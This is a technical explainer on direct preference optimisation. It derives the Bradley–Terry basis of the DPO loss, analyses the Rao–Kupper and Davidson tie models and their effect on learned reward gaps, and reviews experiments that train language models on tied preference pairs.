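# Ties, preference strength and margins in direct preference optimisation

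## How direct preference optimisation uses the Bradley–Terry model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons of its responses. An annotator marks which of two responses to a prompt is better, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to get high rewards from it.

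Both methods need a rule that connects "this response won" to a number that training can increase. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Up to a change of units, it is the same model used for Elo ratings in chess. It has only two outcomes, a win and a loss, but annotators often have more to report, such as that two answers are equally good or that one is far better. A family of modified DPO losses tries to use this information.

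### One number per response

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y to a prompt x a single number, its reward r(x, y). The probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. Any preference model with these two features (a single number for each response, and comparisons that depend only on differences between the numbers) is a scalar model. Bradley–Terry is the scalar model with a logistic curve.

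The logistic curve can be interpreted as a model of how people choose, which economists call a random utility model. Suppose an annotator's impression of a response is its reward plus a random error, and she picks the response that impresses her more. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then their difference follows the logistic distribution, and she picks y₁ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) prove this link for DPO's rewards and base a modified loss on it.

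Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the random error by a noise scale q that can differ from prompt to prompt. The win probability becomes σ((r₁ − r₂)/q), so a larger q brings it closer to 1/2. Doubling both the rewards and q leaves every probability unchanged. Wins and losses alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a small reward difference that people judge consistently from a large one that they judge erratically. Plain Bradley–Terry removes this ambiguity by assuming q = 1 for every prompt.

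### From reward to loss

In this setting the language model is a policy, written π: it gives each response y to the prompt x a probability π(y|x). Training starts from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, usually the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises, for each prompt,

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalises the policy for drifting from the reference. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, multiplied by the coefficient β. A larger β penalises drift more heavily.

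This problem has an exact solution. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

−β E_π[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ].

The denominator looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible responses, and let π* be the denominator divided by Z(x). The objective is then β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. So the best policy is π* itself:

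π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, the optimum takes the reference policy and tilts it towards high-reward responses, more sharply when β is small. Nobody can compute it directly, because Z(x) runs over every text the model could produce. The trick of DPO is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

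Any policy is thus the optimum for some reward, and this equation gives the reward in terms of the policy. The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, what remains is the reward gap:

d = β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

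Computing d takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy in training and two from the reference. (Many papers call d the "reward margin", which invites confusion with the margins that other losses subtract from it.) Under Bradley–Terry the annotator's choice had probability σ(d), and maximising the likelihood of the choices means minimising the DPO loss

−log σ(d).

The slope of this loss in d is −σ(−d), so every pair pushes the gap d upwards. The size of the slope falls from 0.5 at d = 0 to about 0.05 at d = 3, and it keeps shrinking as d grows but never reaches zero.

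The derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model only at the end. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula for the reward gap follows from the KL-regularised objective and holds under any assumption about how people compare responses. A researcher can therefore keep d and replace σ(d) with another probability model. *Direct Preference Optimization* already does this for rankings of several responses, using the Plackett–Luce model, and models with a third outcome for ties can replace σ(d) in the same way.

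Azar and colleagues dropped the comparison model. Their general objective, described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), maximises a non-decreasing function Ψ of the preference probability under a KL penalty. If Bradley–Terry holds, setting Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) gives the same optimum as DPO. Their method, identity preference optimisation, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss and does not assume Bradley–Terry.

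### Strength as the frequency of wins

Imagine a large crowd of annotators who all judge the same two responses, A and B, and let p be the share who prefer A. If d is the reward gap of A over B, the average DPO loss on this pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

Its slope in d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, that is, where

d = log( p / (1 − p) ).

This is the population optimum of plain DPO, the reward gap that training would reach with unlimited data and a flexible enough policy. When 70 per cent of the crowd prefer A, the gap is about 0.85. When the crowd is evenly split, the gap is zero and the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's relative odds for the two responses. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state the same optimum in terms of the policy. The optimal policy's ratio of A's probability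 to B's equals the reference policy's ratio multiplied by (p/(1 − p)) to the power 1/β. The right-hand column below gives that multiplier for β = 0.1.

| Share preferring A (p) | Reward gap (d) | Multiplier on the ratio of A's probability to B's, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 58 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | about 4,800 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | about 3.5 billion |

The multipliers are less extreme than they look, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Spread evenly over a hundred-token response, a factor of 4,800 increases the probability of each token by about 9 per cent. A large multiplier also doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes the more likely one. If B is ten thousand times as likely as A under the reference policy, B is still about twice as likely as A under the optimal policy at p = 0.7.

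Real training also stops well short of the optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured how often preference-tuned models give the preferred response the higher probability, after adjusting for length. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model trained with DPO, did so on 54 per cent of the pairs in one validation set, compared with 98 per cent for a policy at the exact optimum, at the median value of β. The population optimum is therefore best read as showing the direction in which a loss pushes a model, since it poorly predicts where a given model ends up.

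Amini and colleagues write that DPO takes account of the order of two responses but not of how much better one is, and Khorasani and colleagues say much the same. This is true of the loss on one labelled pair, but not quite true of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a stronger preference means a higher rate of winning and produces a larger gap. However, that rate is rarely available. Chen, Malladi and colleagues observe that most preference datasets either use a single rater or publish only the aggregated verdict, and Khorasani and colleagues add that there is often just one comparison per prompt.

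When each pair has one label, a slight preference and an overwhelming one contribute the same term to the loss, −log σ(d). This term keeps shrinking towards zero as the gap d grows and has no minimum at any finite d, so the loss on that pair alone treats one vote for A the same as certainty that A would always win. Some information about how often each response wins does survive, because a network that cannot distinguish two similar pairs has to fit the average of their labels. How much survives is an unplanned result of the network, the data and the length of training.

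### What annotators can record beyond a winner

The smallest addition is an option to mark two responses "equally good". Many DPO pipelines discard such judgements. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite two examples. The developers of Llama 3 trained on pairs where annotators found one response better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar responses. The developers of Qwen2 had a reward model pick the best and worst of several samples. Ordinary DPO thus already uses preference strength to filter the data before training.

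In graded comparisons, annotators rate how much better the winner is, and this rating is the stated strength of the preference. For Llama 2, they chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with an extra option for two responses so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. They left out zero, which would have meant a tie, to stop annotators from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences.

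Annotators in the same project also first rated each response by itself on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, and three to five people judged most pairs. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlates with the stated preference at 0.90, but ratings and comparisons are not interchangeable. Annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, and early attempts to derive comparisons from the ratings gave disappointing reward models. In tasks where a program can score the output, for toxicity or for whether code runs, the difference in scores can replace the human grade.

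Collecting judgements from several annotators per pair should provide the preference frequencies that Bradley–Terry needs, but the processing in HelpSteer2-Preference removes most of them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. They dropped the 10 per cent of tasks in which even those three judgements spread over more than two points. They also excluded from training the 22 per cent of pairs that rounded to zero. Votes of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average to −0.33, so the pair is labelled a tie and left out. Under Bradley–Terry, that two-to-one split, taken at face value, implies a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69, although three votes give only a crude estimate.

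The filtering also makes the labels look more consistent, in large part by deleting disagreements between annotators. In the raw judgements, annotators agreed only moderately on direction and strength together, scoring 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Agreement was 0.878 for the 7,118 pairs that remained.

A larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains 40,476 comparisons on the same scale from more than 6,400 annotators, but their grades may not be comparable. The labels cluster near −2 and 2 on general, science and coding prompts, which one contractor handled, and around zero on multilingual prompts, which another handled. The researchers suggest that the first contractor may have trained its annotators to state stronger preferences, or that the multilingual prompts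 may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. If the first explanation is right, "better" from one contractor's annotators and "slightly better" from the other's could describe the same difference in quality, but a loss that converts grades into reward gaps would treat them as different.

All these data can enter the DPO likelihood, as a third outcome, as an amount subtracted from d, or as a target for d. How much they help depends on what is wrong with binary Bradley–Terry training. If the problem is that one vote is a coarse measurement of a sound underlying reward, a finer measurement should bring d closer to its proper value. But the problem may instead be the Bradley–Terry assumption or the class of policies. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies what happens to DPO when the assumption fails, and cites work in which limits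 on the class of policies keep DPO from representing the true reward even when the assumption holds. More detailed labels do not obviously help with either problem, because almost every method that uses them still gives each response one number. It is therefore unclear whether ties and strength labels repair the model or only refine its estimates while its faults remain.

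## Two statistical models of ties: Rao–Kupper and Davidson

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, so one response has to win even if the two differ only by a comma. Statisticians faced this problem in taste tests and sports leagues long before language models existed. Two of their solutions, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970, have since been used in DPO. Both models still give each response a single scalar score, and each adds one tie parameter, ν.

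The algebra is shorter with ρ = exp(d), the odds that Bradley–Terry gives the first response against the second.

### A threshold below which judges see no difference

In the random utility reading of Bradley–Terry, an annotator perceives a difference of d plus a logistic error and picks whichever response comes out ahead. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, writes the resulting probability as an area under the logistic density, starting at −d:

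σ(d) = ¼ ∫ sech²(y/2) dy, from y = −d to ∞.

Rao and Kupper objected that some judges' senses are not sharp enough to register small differences. As Chen and colleagues recount in their paper on ties in DPO, the remedy was a threshold α. If the perceived difference exceeds α in either direction, the judge names a winner. Otherwise she declares a tie. The integral now starts at α − d, so the first response wins with probability σ(d − α) and loses with probability σ(−d − α). With ν = exp(α), these become

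P(win) = ρ / (ρ + ν),  P(loss) = 1 / (1 + νρ).

Subtracting both from one leaves the tie:

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ρ / ((ρ + ν)(1 + νρ)) = (ν² − 1) P(win) P(loss).

At d = 0 each response wins with probability 1/(1 + ν), and the tie rate is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1). Setting ν = 1 removes the threshold and reduces the model to Bradley–Terry. Setting ν = 3 makes equally good responses tie half the time. The threshold is then log 3, so a response must seem better by about 1.10 to win. Under Bradley–Terry, a response that is truly better by that amount wins three out of four comparisons.

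### Ties that leave the odds alone

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds of winning against losing to equal the ratio of the two strengths, ρ. The Rao–Kupper model does not satisfy this axiom. At d = 1 and ν = 3, its odds are 4.35, while the axiom requires 2.72.

Davidson kept the rule and added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. These two conditions fix the model. Let p be the probability that the first response loses. Luce's rule makes its probability of winning ρp, and the second condition makes the probability of a tie 2ν√(ρp · p) = 2ν√ρ p. The three must sum to one, so p = 1/(1 + ρ + 2ν√ρ) and

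P(win) = ρ / (1 + ρ + 2ν√ρ),
P(tie) = 2ν√ρ / (1 + ρ + 2ν√ρ),
P(loss) = 1 / (1 + ρ + 2ν√ρ).

The tie rate at d = 0 is ν/(1 + ν), which is one half for ν = 1, and ν = 0 brings back Bradley–Terry. (Papers differ on whether to write the factor 2 separately, so a published Davidson parameter may be twice the ν used here.)

When ν = 1, the denominator becomes (1 + √ρ)², and the probabilities are σ(d/2)² for a win, σ(−d/2)² for a loss and 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2) for a tie. These are the outcome probabilities for two independent Bradley–Terry votes, each at half the true gap, with a tie whenever the votes split.

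Chen and colleagues use ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson because they assume that equally matched responses tie half the time. They did not estimate either value from human judgements. With these settings, the two models give the same probabilities at d = 0 but different ones as d moves away from 0.

| Gap d | Rao–Kupper (ν = 3): win / tie / loss | Davidson (ν = 1): win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
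| 0 | 0.250 / 0.500 / 0.250 | 0.250 / 0.500 / 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475 / 0.415 / 0.109 | 0.387 / 0.470 / 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.870 / 0.114 / 0.016 | 0.668 / 0.298 / 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.980 / 0.018 / 0.002 | 0.854 / 0.140 / 0.006 |

When the gap d is large, the probability of a tie falls in proportion to exp(−d) under Rao–Kupper but only exp(−d/2) under Davidson. At d = 5 under Davidson, the stronger response wins 148 times for every loss, yet one comparison in seven is still a tie. That seems high for such an uneven pair, although it depends on what makes people declare ties.

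The two models fit real votes about equally well. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both to 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. The average negative log-likelihood per vote, where lower is better, was 1.0095 for Rao–Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson. Neither model fitted the ties well. The root-mean-square error in the number of ties between two chatbots was 104 votes for Rao–Kupper and 110 for Davidson, roughly twice the error for wins.

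### What Bradley–Terry learns when ties disappear

Most preference datasets contain no ties, either because someone removed them or because the annotators had to choose. If one of the tie models is true and a developer fits plain Bradley–Terry to such a dataset, the population optimum is the log-odds of wins to losses in the data, which depends on whether ties were removed or annotators had to choose.

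Dropping them is harmless under Davidson. The odds among the decided comparisons are P(win)/P(loss) = ρ, so the fitted gap is exactly d for any ν. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, list this among the model's well-known properties. Under Rao–Kupper the same ratio is ρ(1 + νρ)/(ρ + ν), and the fitted gap is

d + log( (1 + νρ) / (ν + ρ) ).

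At d = 1 and ν = 3 the extra term is log(9.15/5.72) = 0.47, so the fitted gap is about 1.47. Dropping ties exaggerates the preference because the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker response's wins than of the stronger response's. The exaggeration grows with the gap but never exceeds log ν.

The other possibility is that annotators settle each tie by tossing a coin. Each response then gains half the tie probability. Under Rao–Kupper the odds become

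(P(win) + ½P(tie)) / (P(loss) + ½P(tie)) = ρ(1 + ν² + 2νρ) / (2ν + (1 + ν²)ρ),

which at d = 1 and ν = 3 is 2.155, a fitted gap of 0.77. Under Davidson they are (ρ + ν√ρ)/(1 + ν√ρ). For ν = 1 this simplifies to √ρ, so the fitted gap is d/2 and a true gap of 1 becomes exactly 0.5. The two-vote interpretation explains the halving: tossing a coin over a split is the same as keeping one of the two half-strength votes at random.

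| True gap | Rao–Kupper, ties dropped | Rao–Kupper, coin flip | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 2.54 | 3 | 1.5 |

Counting a tie as half a win and half a loss gives the same optimum as the coin flip. Ameli and colleagues trace this way of counting ties to Chatbot Arena's ranking method.

For small gaps, these results reduce to multipliers. Let t be the tie rate between equally good responses. Under Rao–Kupper, dropping ties multiplies the gap by 1 + t and the coin flip multiplies it by 1 − t². Under Davidson, the multipliers are 1 and 1 − t. The effect of coin flips therefore depends heavily on t. In the arena votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed, 20.4 per cent were ties. If t were 0.2, coin flips would shrink small gaps by 4 per cent under Rao–Kupper and 20 per cent under Davidson. At the conventional t of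 0.5, they shrink them by 25 and 50 per cent.

Neither treatment of ties changes which response has the higher reward. Shrinking every reward gap by the same proportion also matters little for DPO, because developers can compensate by adjusting β, which they tune anyway. If coin flips halve every gap, for example, training with half the usual β produces the same policy as the true gaps would have with the usual β. Rao–Kupper distorts large and small gaps by different proportions, so no single β can fully correct the distortion.

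Dropping ties also discards information, even when the Davidson model is right and the fitted gap is correct, because a tie is evidence that the gap is small. If ν is known and equal to 1, ties supply about 11 per cent of the Fisher information about d (a measure of how precisely the data determine it) at d = 1, and more than half at d = 3, where a tie is unexpected.

### The bias result for reward models

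Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, turned the coin-flip calculation into a theorem about reward models and DPO. They assume that human preferences follow Rao–Kupper and that annotators who are denied a tie option choose at random between responses they find equal. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model then learns the gap

d + log( (2ν + (1 + ν²)exp(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−d)) ),

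which is the Rao–Kupper coin-flip formula in another form. The bias always has the opposite sign to d and never exceeds log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)) in size, or 0.51 for ν = 3. Liu and colleagues argue that this is large in practice. They point to Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. On 83.6 per cent of its pairs the average gap lay between −0.6 and 2.94.

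The bias depends heavily on the assumption that a judge forced to break a tie flips a coin. In the threshold model, a judge who declares a tie has still perceived a difference smaller than α. If she follows that faint impression when forced to choose, she picks the first response with probability σ(d), and Bradley–Terry is exactly right. The full bias appears only if impressions below the threshold carry no information. HelpSteer2-Preference annotators often preferred one of two responses they had rated equally helpful, which gives some reason to doubt this. The true bias probably lies between zero and the figure in the theorem.

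Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, their algorithm treats the model's current gap as the shrunken one, solves the formula for the unshrunken gap, and puts that value into the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. As printed, the correction seems to go in the wrong direction. With a true gap of 1 and ν = 3, the forced choices have log-odds of 0.77. Training settles when the unshrunken value equals 0.77, which happens when the model's own gap is only 0.58, further from the truth than with no correction. To recover 1, the loss should instead contain the shrunken version of the model's gap. That would act like an offset subtracted from the gap when it is positive, which is how Liu and colleagues describe their method. Their experiments may still have used the right sign.

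Their first experiment drew labels from Rao–Kupper using an invented reward function, so the true gaps were known. They trained two copies of the same network, one fitting Rao–Kupper to labels that included ties and the other fitting Bradley–Terry after coin flips replaced the ties. The Bradley–Terry copy's average error in the gap was larger by 0.021, 0.024 and 0.035 for ν = 2, 5 and 10. The direction is consistent with the theorem, but these differences are much smaller than its limits of 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62, possibly because many of the true gaps were near zero, where the bias vanishes.

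Liu and colleagues next tested the correction itself on Pythia-160M, a very small open language model, trained for one epoch on HH-RLHF. The share of test pairs on which the preferred response had the higher reward rose from 0.533 with plain DPO to 0.558, 0.604 and 0.596 for ν = 2, 5 and 10. This gain does not fit easily with a theory of shrunken gaps, because this accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, which shrinkage never changes. The gain must therefore come from some effect on the course of training, though it may also be partly noise. All four figures are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of about that size, and on 240 pairs the best result is 17 more correct than plain DPO. With the larger Pythia-2.8B and ν = 5, the corrected model beat plain DPO in 55.8 per cent of comparisons when Llama3-70b was the judge and 53.7 per cent when Qwen2-72b was, with tied verdicts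 excluded from both figures.

For their last experiment, Liu and colleagues had the same two judge models mark pairs in HH-RLHF as ties if the two responses were equally good. Of the more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties and Qwen marked 3,553. They then trained one model on the Rao–Kupper likelihood with ties and another with ordinary DPO, and varied the share of tied pairs in the data. The Rao–Kupper model's win rate rose with that share and was well above 50 per cent when every training pair was a tie. That comparison favours the Rao–Kupper model, because ordinary DPO trained on ties learns to separate responses that the labelling model marked as equal.

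The tie counts are also hard to reconcile with ν = 5, the value used here, which implies that equally good responses tie two-thirds of the time. Across the range of gaps that Wang, Zheng and colleagues found, Rao–Kupper with ν = 5 would give every pair a tie probability of at least 9 per cent, even after undoing the shrinkage. The judge models rated about 0.5 and 2.2 per cent of pairs as ties. Human annotators may choose ties more often, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human-labelled ties to check this.

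### What a tie can mean

Rao–Kupper treats a tie as the judge's failure to tell two responses apart, so ν depends partly on the judge. A hurried annotator has a higher threshold than an expert, so the same two responses can tie for the annotator but not for the expert.

Wins and losses reveal only d divided by the noise scale q, but in a threshold model the tie rate also reveals the threshold α divided by q. If α were the same for every prompt, we could use it as a unit of measurement and estimate from ties how noisy each prompt is. However, the arena votes suggest that tie-proneness varies a good deal. When Ameli and colleagues replaced the single ν with one built from ten parameters per chatbot, the error in tie counts on held-out votes fell from 67 to 32 under Rao–Kupper and from 70 to 31 under Davidson. With twenty parameters per chatbot, the improvement disappeared, apparently because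 of overfitting.

Part of that variation may come from the prompts. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that a draw in an arena more often means that the query was easy than that the two models are equally able. They had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries with a difficulty of 0 and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0, where both models can reach the same correct answer. Most other scores made no significant difference. Across all 106,000 votes in the same dataset, the gap between two models' ratings barely predicted draws. Draws became rarer, by 4 to 11 per cent, only in the tenth of votes with the most unequal models.

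That flat pattern is weaker evidence against the tie models than it looks. A difference of 100 Elo points is a gap of only 0.58. If evenly matched models draw 36 per cent of the time, Davidson predicts 3 per cent fewer draws at 100 points and 10 per cent fewer at 200, while Rao–Kupper predicts 7 and 24 per cent fewer. The arena result may be about what Davidson predicts, depending on how far apart the most unevenly matched models were.

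Tang and colleagues also tested whether draws help a rating system. They ran four systems over three arena datasets in which 30 to 40 per cent of votes were draws, predicting each outcome before updating the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.0 per cent in relative terms, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. For online Bradley–Terry on search queries, accuracy rose from 46.3 to 47.3 per cent. Discarding an equal number of randomly chosen votes gave no such gain.

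These findings matter less for DPO than for leaderboards, because an arena rating describes a model across all prompts, whereas d compares two particular responses. If two chatbots both answer an easy question correctly, the answers are equally good and d should be near zero, even if the chatbots differ greatly in ability. In both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, a tie is evidence that d is near zero, which is correct in this case. However, the arena findings do cast doubt on using the same ν for every prompt.

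Two responses to a hard prompt can tie because both fail. Liu and colleagues let their judge models answer "Neither" or "Both" when asked which response was more helpful. The tie models discard this distinction, since two excellent answers and two useless ones give the same gap of zero. Training on either kind of tie keeps the relative odds of the two responses near those of the reference policy, and the policy gets no signal that both responses were bad.

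Incomparability fits these models least well. One response may be accurate but cold and another kind but slightly wrong, and an annotator may decline to rank them even though she sees the differences. A small experiment could distinguish this from equality. Suppose most judges call A and B tied. An editor then improves A, and most judges prefer the new version to the old one but still call it tied with B. The same happens when the editor improves B and the judges compare it with the original A. Rao–Kupper cannot produce these results. Under that model, most judges call a pair tied only if the gap is smaller than α in size, and most prefer an improved version only if it beats the original by more than α. The first improvement therefore implies that A started out below B, and the second that B started out below A. Davidson leads to the same contradiction. A separate ν for each pair would remove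 it, but a tie would then be poor evidence that two rewards are close.

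## Training a language model on tied pairs

The developers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 kept near-equal responses out of their DPO data in 2024. One reason to do so is that plain DPO requires a winner in every pair, so a tied pair has to be labelled arbitrarily, and training then favours whichever response was labelled the winner.

This filtering wastes judgements that somebody paid for, and some ties remain anyway. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) found identical scores in 17.0 per cent of all pairs in UltraFeedback, a large dataset in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt, and in 12.1 per cent of the pairs in a "binarised" version popular for DPO. One of these tied pairs answers a question about Ninette de Valois's profession. Both responses name ballet and score 8.5, but the dataset marks one as better. Users declared a tie in 29.4 per cent of votes in a public set of Chatbot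 Arena conversations.

### Losses with a third outcome

Chen and colleagues replace σ(d) with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson probabilities and call the resulting methods DPO-RK and DPO-D. Each training pair carries a flag for a win or a tie, and the loss is minus the log-probability of that outcome. For DPO-RK, with ν = exp(α), the losses are

win: −log σ(d − α)
tie: −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(ν² − 1).

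For DPO-D they are

win: log(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2))
tie: log(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2)) + d/2 − log(2ν).

The final term in each tie loss is constant while ν is fixed, so it does not affect training. For DPO-RK, the slope of the loss with respect to d is −σ(α − d) on a win and σ(α + d) − σ(α − d) on a tie. For DPO-D with ν = 1, it is −σ(−d/2) on a win and σ(d/2) − ½ on a tie. The win slopes are always negative, so training on wins raises d. The tie slopes have the same sign as d, so training on ties moves d towards zero. The table gives the sizes of these slopes for Chen and colleagues' settings, ν = 3 for DPO-RK and ν = 1 for DPO-D.

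| Gap d | Upward push on a win: DPO / DPO-RK / DPO-D | Downward pull on a tie: DPO-RK / DPO-D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.75 / 0.50 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 / 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 / 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.98 / 0.42 |

Chen and colleagues describe the pull towards zero as a mechanism that DPO lacks, which is true when a tied pair has one label, because plain DPO then pushes the gap in the same direction whatever its size. But if the pair enters the data twice, once with each response as the winner, DPO does pull the gap towards zero. The two pushes cancel at d = 0, and together they shrink any other gap.

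With ν fixed, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both treat a tie as a win in each direction. Under Rao–Kupper, the probability of a tie is proportional to P(win) times P(loss), so after taking logarithms the tie loss is the sum of the losses for a win by each response, apart from a constant. Davidson's tie probability is proportional to the geometric mean of P(win) and P(loss), so its tie loss is half that sum, again apart from a constant. Both methods differ from plain DPO in the shape of the win loss, which for DPO-RK is the DPO loss with a fixed offset, and in the weight of a tie relative to a win.

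At ν = 1, DPO-D with coefficient β is equivalent to plain two-outcome DPO with coefficient β/2, trained on data that contain every win twice and every tie once in each direction. A win has probability σ(d/2)², so its loss is −2 log σ(d/2). The loss for a tie is −log σ(d/2) − log σ(−d/2) plus a constant. Since d is proportional to β, halving d is the same as halving β.

### Why ties hold a policy near its reference

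Suppose many annotators judge the same pair, and shares w, t and l of them report a win, a tie and a loss for the first response. Setting the average slope to zero gives the population optimum. For DPO-D with ν = 1 it is

d = 2 log( (w + t/2) / (l + t/2) ),

and for DPO-RK it is the gap at which, with ρ = exp(d),

ρ(ρ + ν) / (1 + νρ) = (w + t) / (l + t).

With 60 per cent wins, 30 per cent ties and 10 per cent losses, the DPO-D objective reaches its minimum at a gap of 2.20, and DPO-RK with ν = 3 at 1.45. Plain DPO reaches its minimum at 1.79 if the developer drops the ties, and at 0.81 if each tie enters the data twice, once in each direction. When all the annotators report a tie, the objectives that use the tie reach their minimum at a gap of zero.

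At a gap of zero the policy keeps the reference policy's relative odds for the two responses, and Chen and colleagues use this property to explain why tied data act as a regulariser. (The 2024 version of their paper multiplies the plain DPO optimum, log(p/(1 − p)), by an extra β, which does no harm here because the logarithm is zero for a tie.)

One tie constrains only two responses, but if A ties with B and B ties with C, the policy has to keep the reference's proportions among all three. If every response tied with every other, the policy would have to equal the reference. In a mixed dataset, wins move probability from worse responses to better ones, and ties preserve the reference's proportions among equally good ones. This matches the objective behind DPO, whose optimal policy changes the proportions between two responses only if their rewards differ. A policy trained on accurate ties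 should therefore stay closer to the reference without losing any reward.

### Translation and summarisation

Chen and colleagues first tested this on translation with BLOOMZ-mt-7b, an open multilingual model. They sampled 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half the training data were ties. Plain DPO treated the translation with the slightly higher score in each tied pair as the winner. The Chinese–English set had about 16,000 pairs and the French–English set about 800.

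For summarisation, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. These comparisons had no tie label, so the team first trained a DPO model on all of them, then relabelled the pair with the smallest reward gap for each post as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15.3 per cent of the pairs. They used PairRM, a small reward model, to compare the finished models' summaries with 256 human-written ones.

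They repeated training with many values of β and plotted performance against the KL divergence from the reference model. The table gives the best score for each method, with the KL divergence in brackets. When several runs shared the best score, it shows the run with the lowest divergence.

| Method and data | Chinese–English, BLEURT (KL) | Summaries, win rate in % (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 37.5 |
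| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 71.5 (57.1) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18.2) | 69.5 (70.7) |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (11.7) | 68.0 (12.5) |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (13.3) | 71.5 (54.1) |

The table leaves out one Chinese–English run of plain DPO on clear pairs (β = 0.1), which scored 67.7 by exploiting the metric. Its translations were three times as long as the references, and its KL divergence was 174. No Chinese–English run with ties in the data failed this way at any β.

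Adding ties to plain DPO lowered its best score on both tasks. On Chinese–English, DPO-RK and DPO-D matched the score of DPO trained on clear pairs at less than half the divergence. However, the largest β that Chen and colleagues tried for DPO on clear pairs was 1.55, and that run still scored 67.1 at a divergence of 29. A larger β might have reduced the divergence further without lowering the score. At similar divergences the advantage disappears, since DPO-RK scored 66.9 at a divergence of 28.6.

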